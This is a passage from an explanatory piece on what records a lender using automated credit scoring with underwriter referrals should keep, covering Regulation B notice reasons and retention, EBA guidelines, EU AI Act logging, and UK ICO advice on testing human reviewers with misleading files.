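Suppose an underwriter declines the baker. The baker's 6 percent default probability was in the band, so the notice might cite a short credit history from the score and falling income from the tax returns. If the baker had scored well above the band and been referred because of a mismatched address, the reasons should come only from the underwriter's assessment. A lender therefore needs to record what triggered each referral as well as the final decision. Software that prints the four worst factors in the score on every notice would give many referred applicants the wrong reasons.

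This rule also limits overrides based on a hunch, because an underwriter who declines a passing applicant that way has no specific reason to put in the notice. Legal 500 notes that the rule covers business credit too, although the notice procedures differ for some business applicants.

Regulation B requires lenders to keep the records of a consumer application for 25 months after they notify the applicant of the decision. The OCC thought a loan's quality might take 18 to 24 months to become clear, so a lender that deletes files as soon as the law allows will lose the inputs and reasons for its decisions at about the time it could first learn from them.

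### European records and British test cases

The European Banking Authority, which writes common guidelines for bank supervision in the EU, comes closer than the American agencies to describing the evidence a tiered lender should keep on file. Under its guidelines on loan origination and monitoring, which have applied since June 2021, a bank's credit policy should specify the products, segments and limits for which it allows automated decisions. An exposure cap on the automatic tier is one such limit.

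Under the guidelines, a bank should also understand its model's data, assumptions and limitations, compare the model's predictions with later results, and have procedures for overriding the model and escalating cases to senior staff. It should document how it uses the model's output in decisions and monitor how automated decisions affect the quality of its loans. A separate default rate for each tier, as in the monthly report, would provide evidence of that monitoring.

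The EU's AI Act adds a duty to keep logs, which starts for credit systems in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties. The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how it operated and spot risks. A lender that uses the system must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

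Keeping logs for six months leaves enough time to investigate a complaint or a faulty software update, but most bad loans will not have defaulted by then. The logs also record only what the system did. They could show that it sent the baker's file to underwriter 12 at 9:14, and perhaps when the decision came back, but not what the underwriter learned from the tax returns, which the lender has to record separately.

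Britain's Information Commissioner's Office suggests testing reviewers with deliberately misleading data that leads the system to a wrong answer, to see whether they disagree with it. It also warns that if reviewers nearly always accept the system's output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it, their decisions may legally count as solely automated.

A lender that uses test files has to make them look real without affecting a real person. It could copy an old application, change the name and count the salary twice, so that the model recommends approval. The file must not trigger a credit bureau search or a payment, and the lender has to remove it from the monthly figures. The lender should also vary the type of mistake, because underwriters who learn that every test involves a salary will check only salaries.
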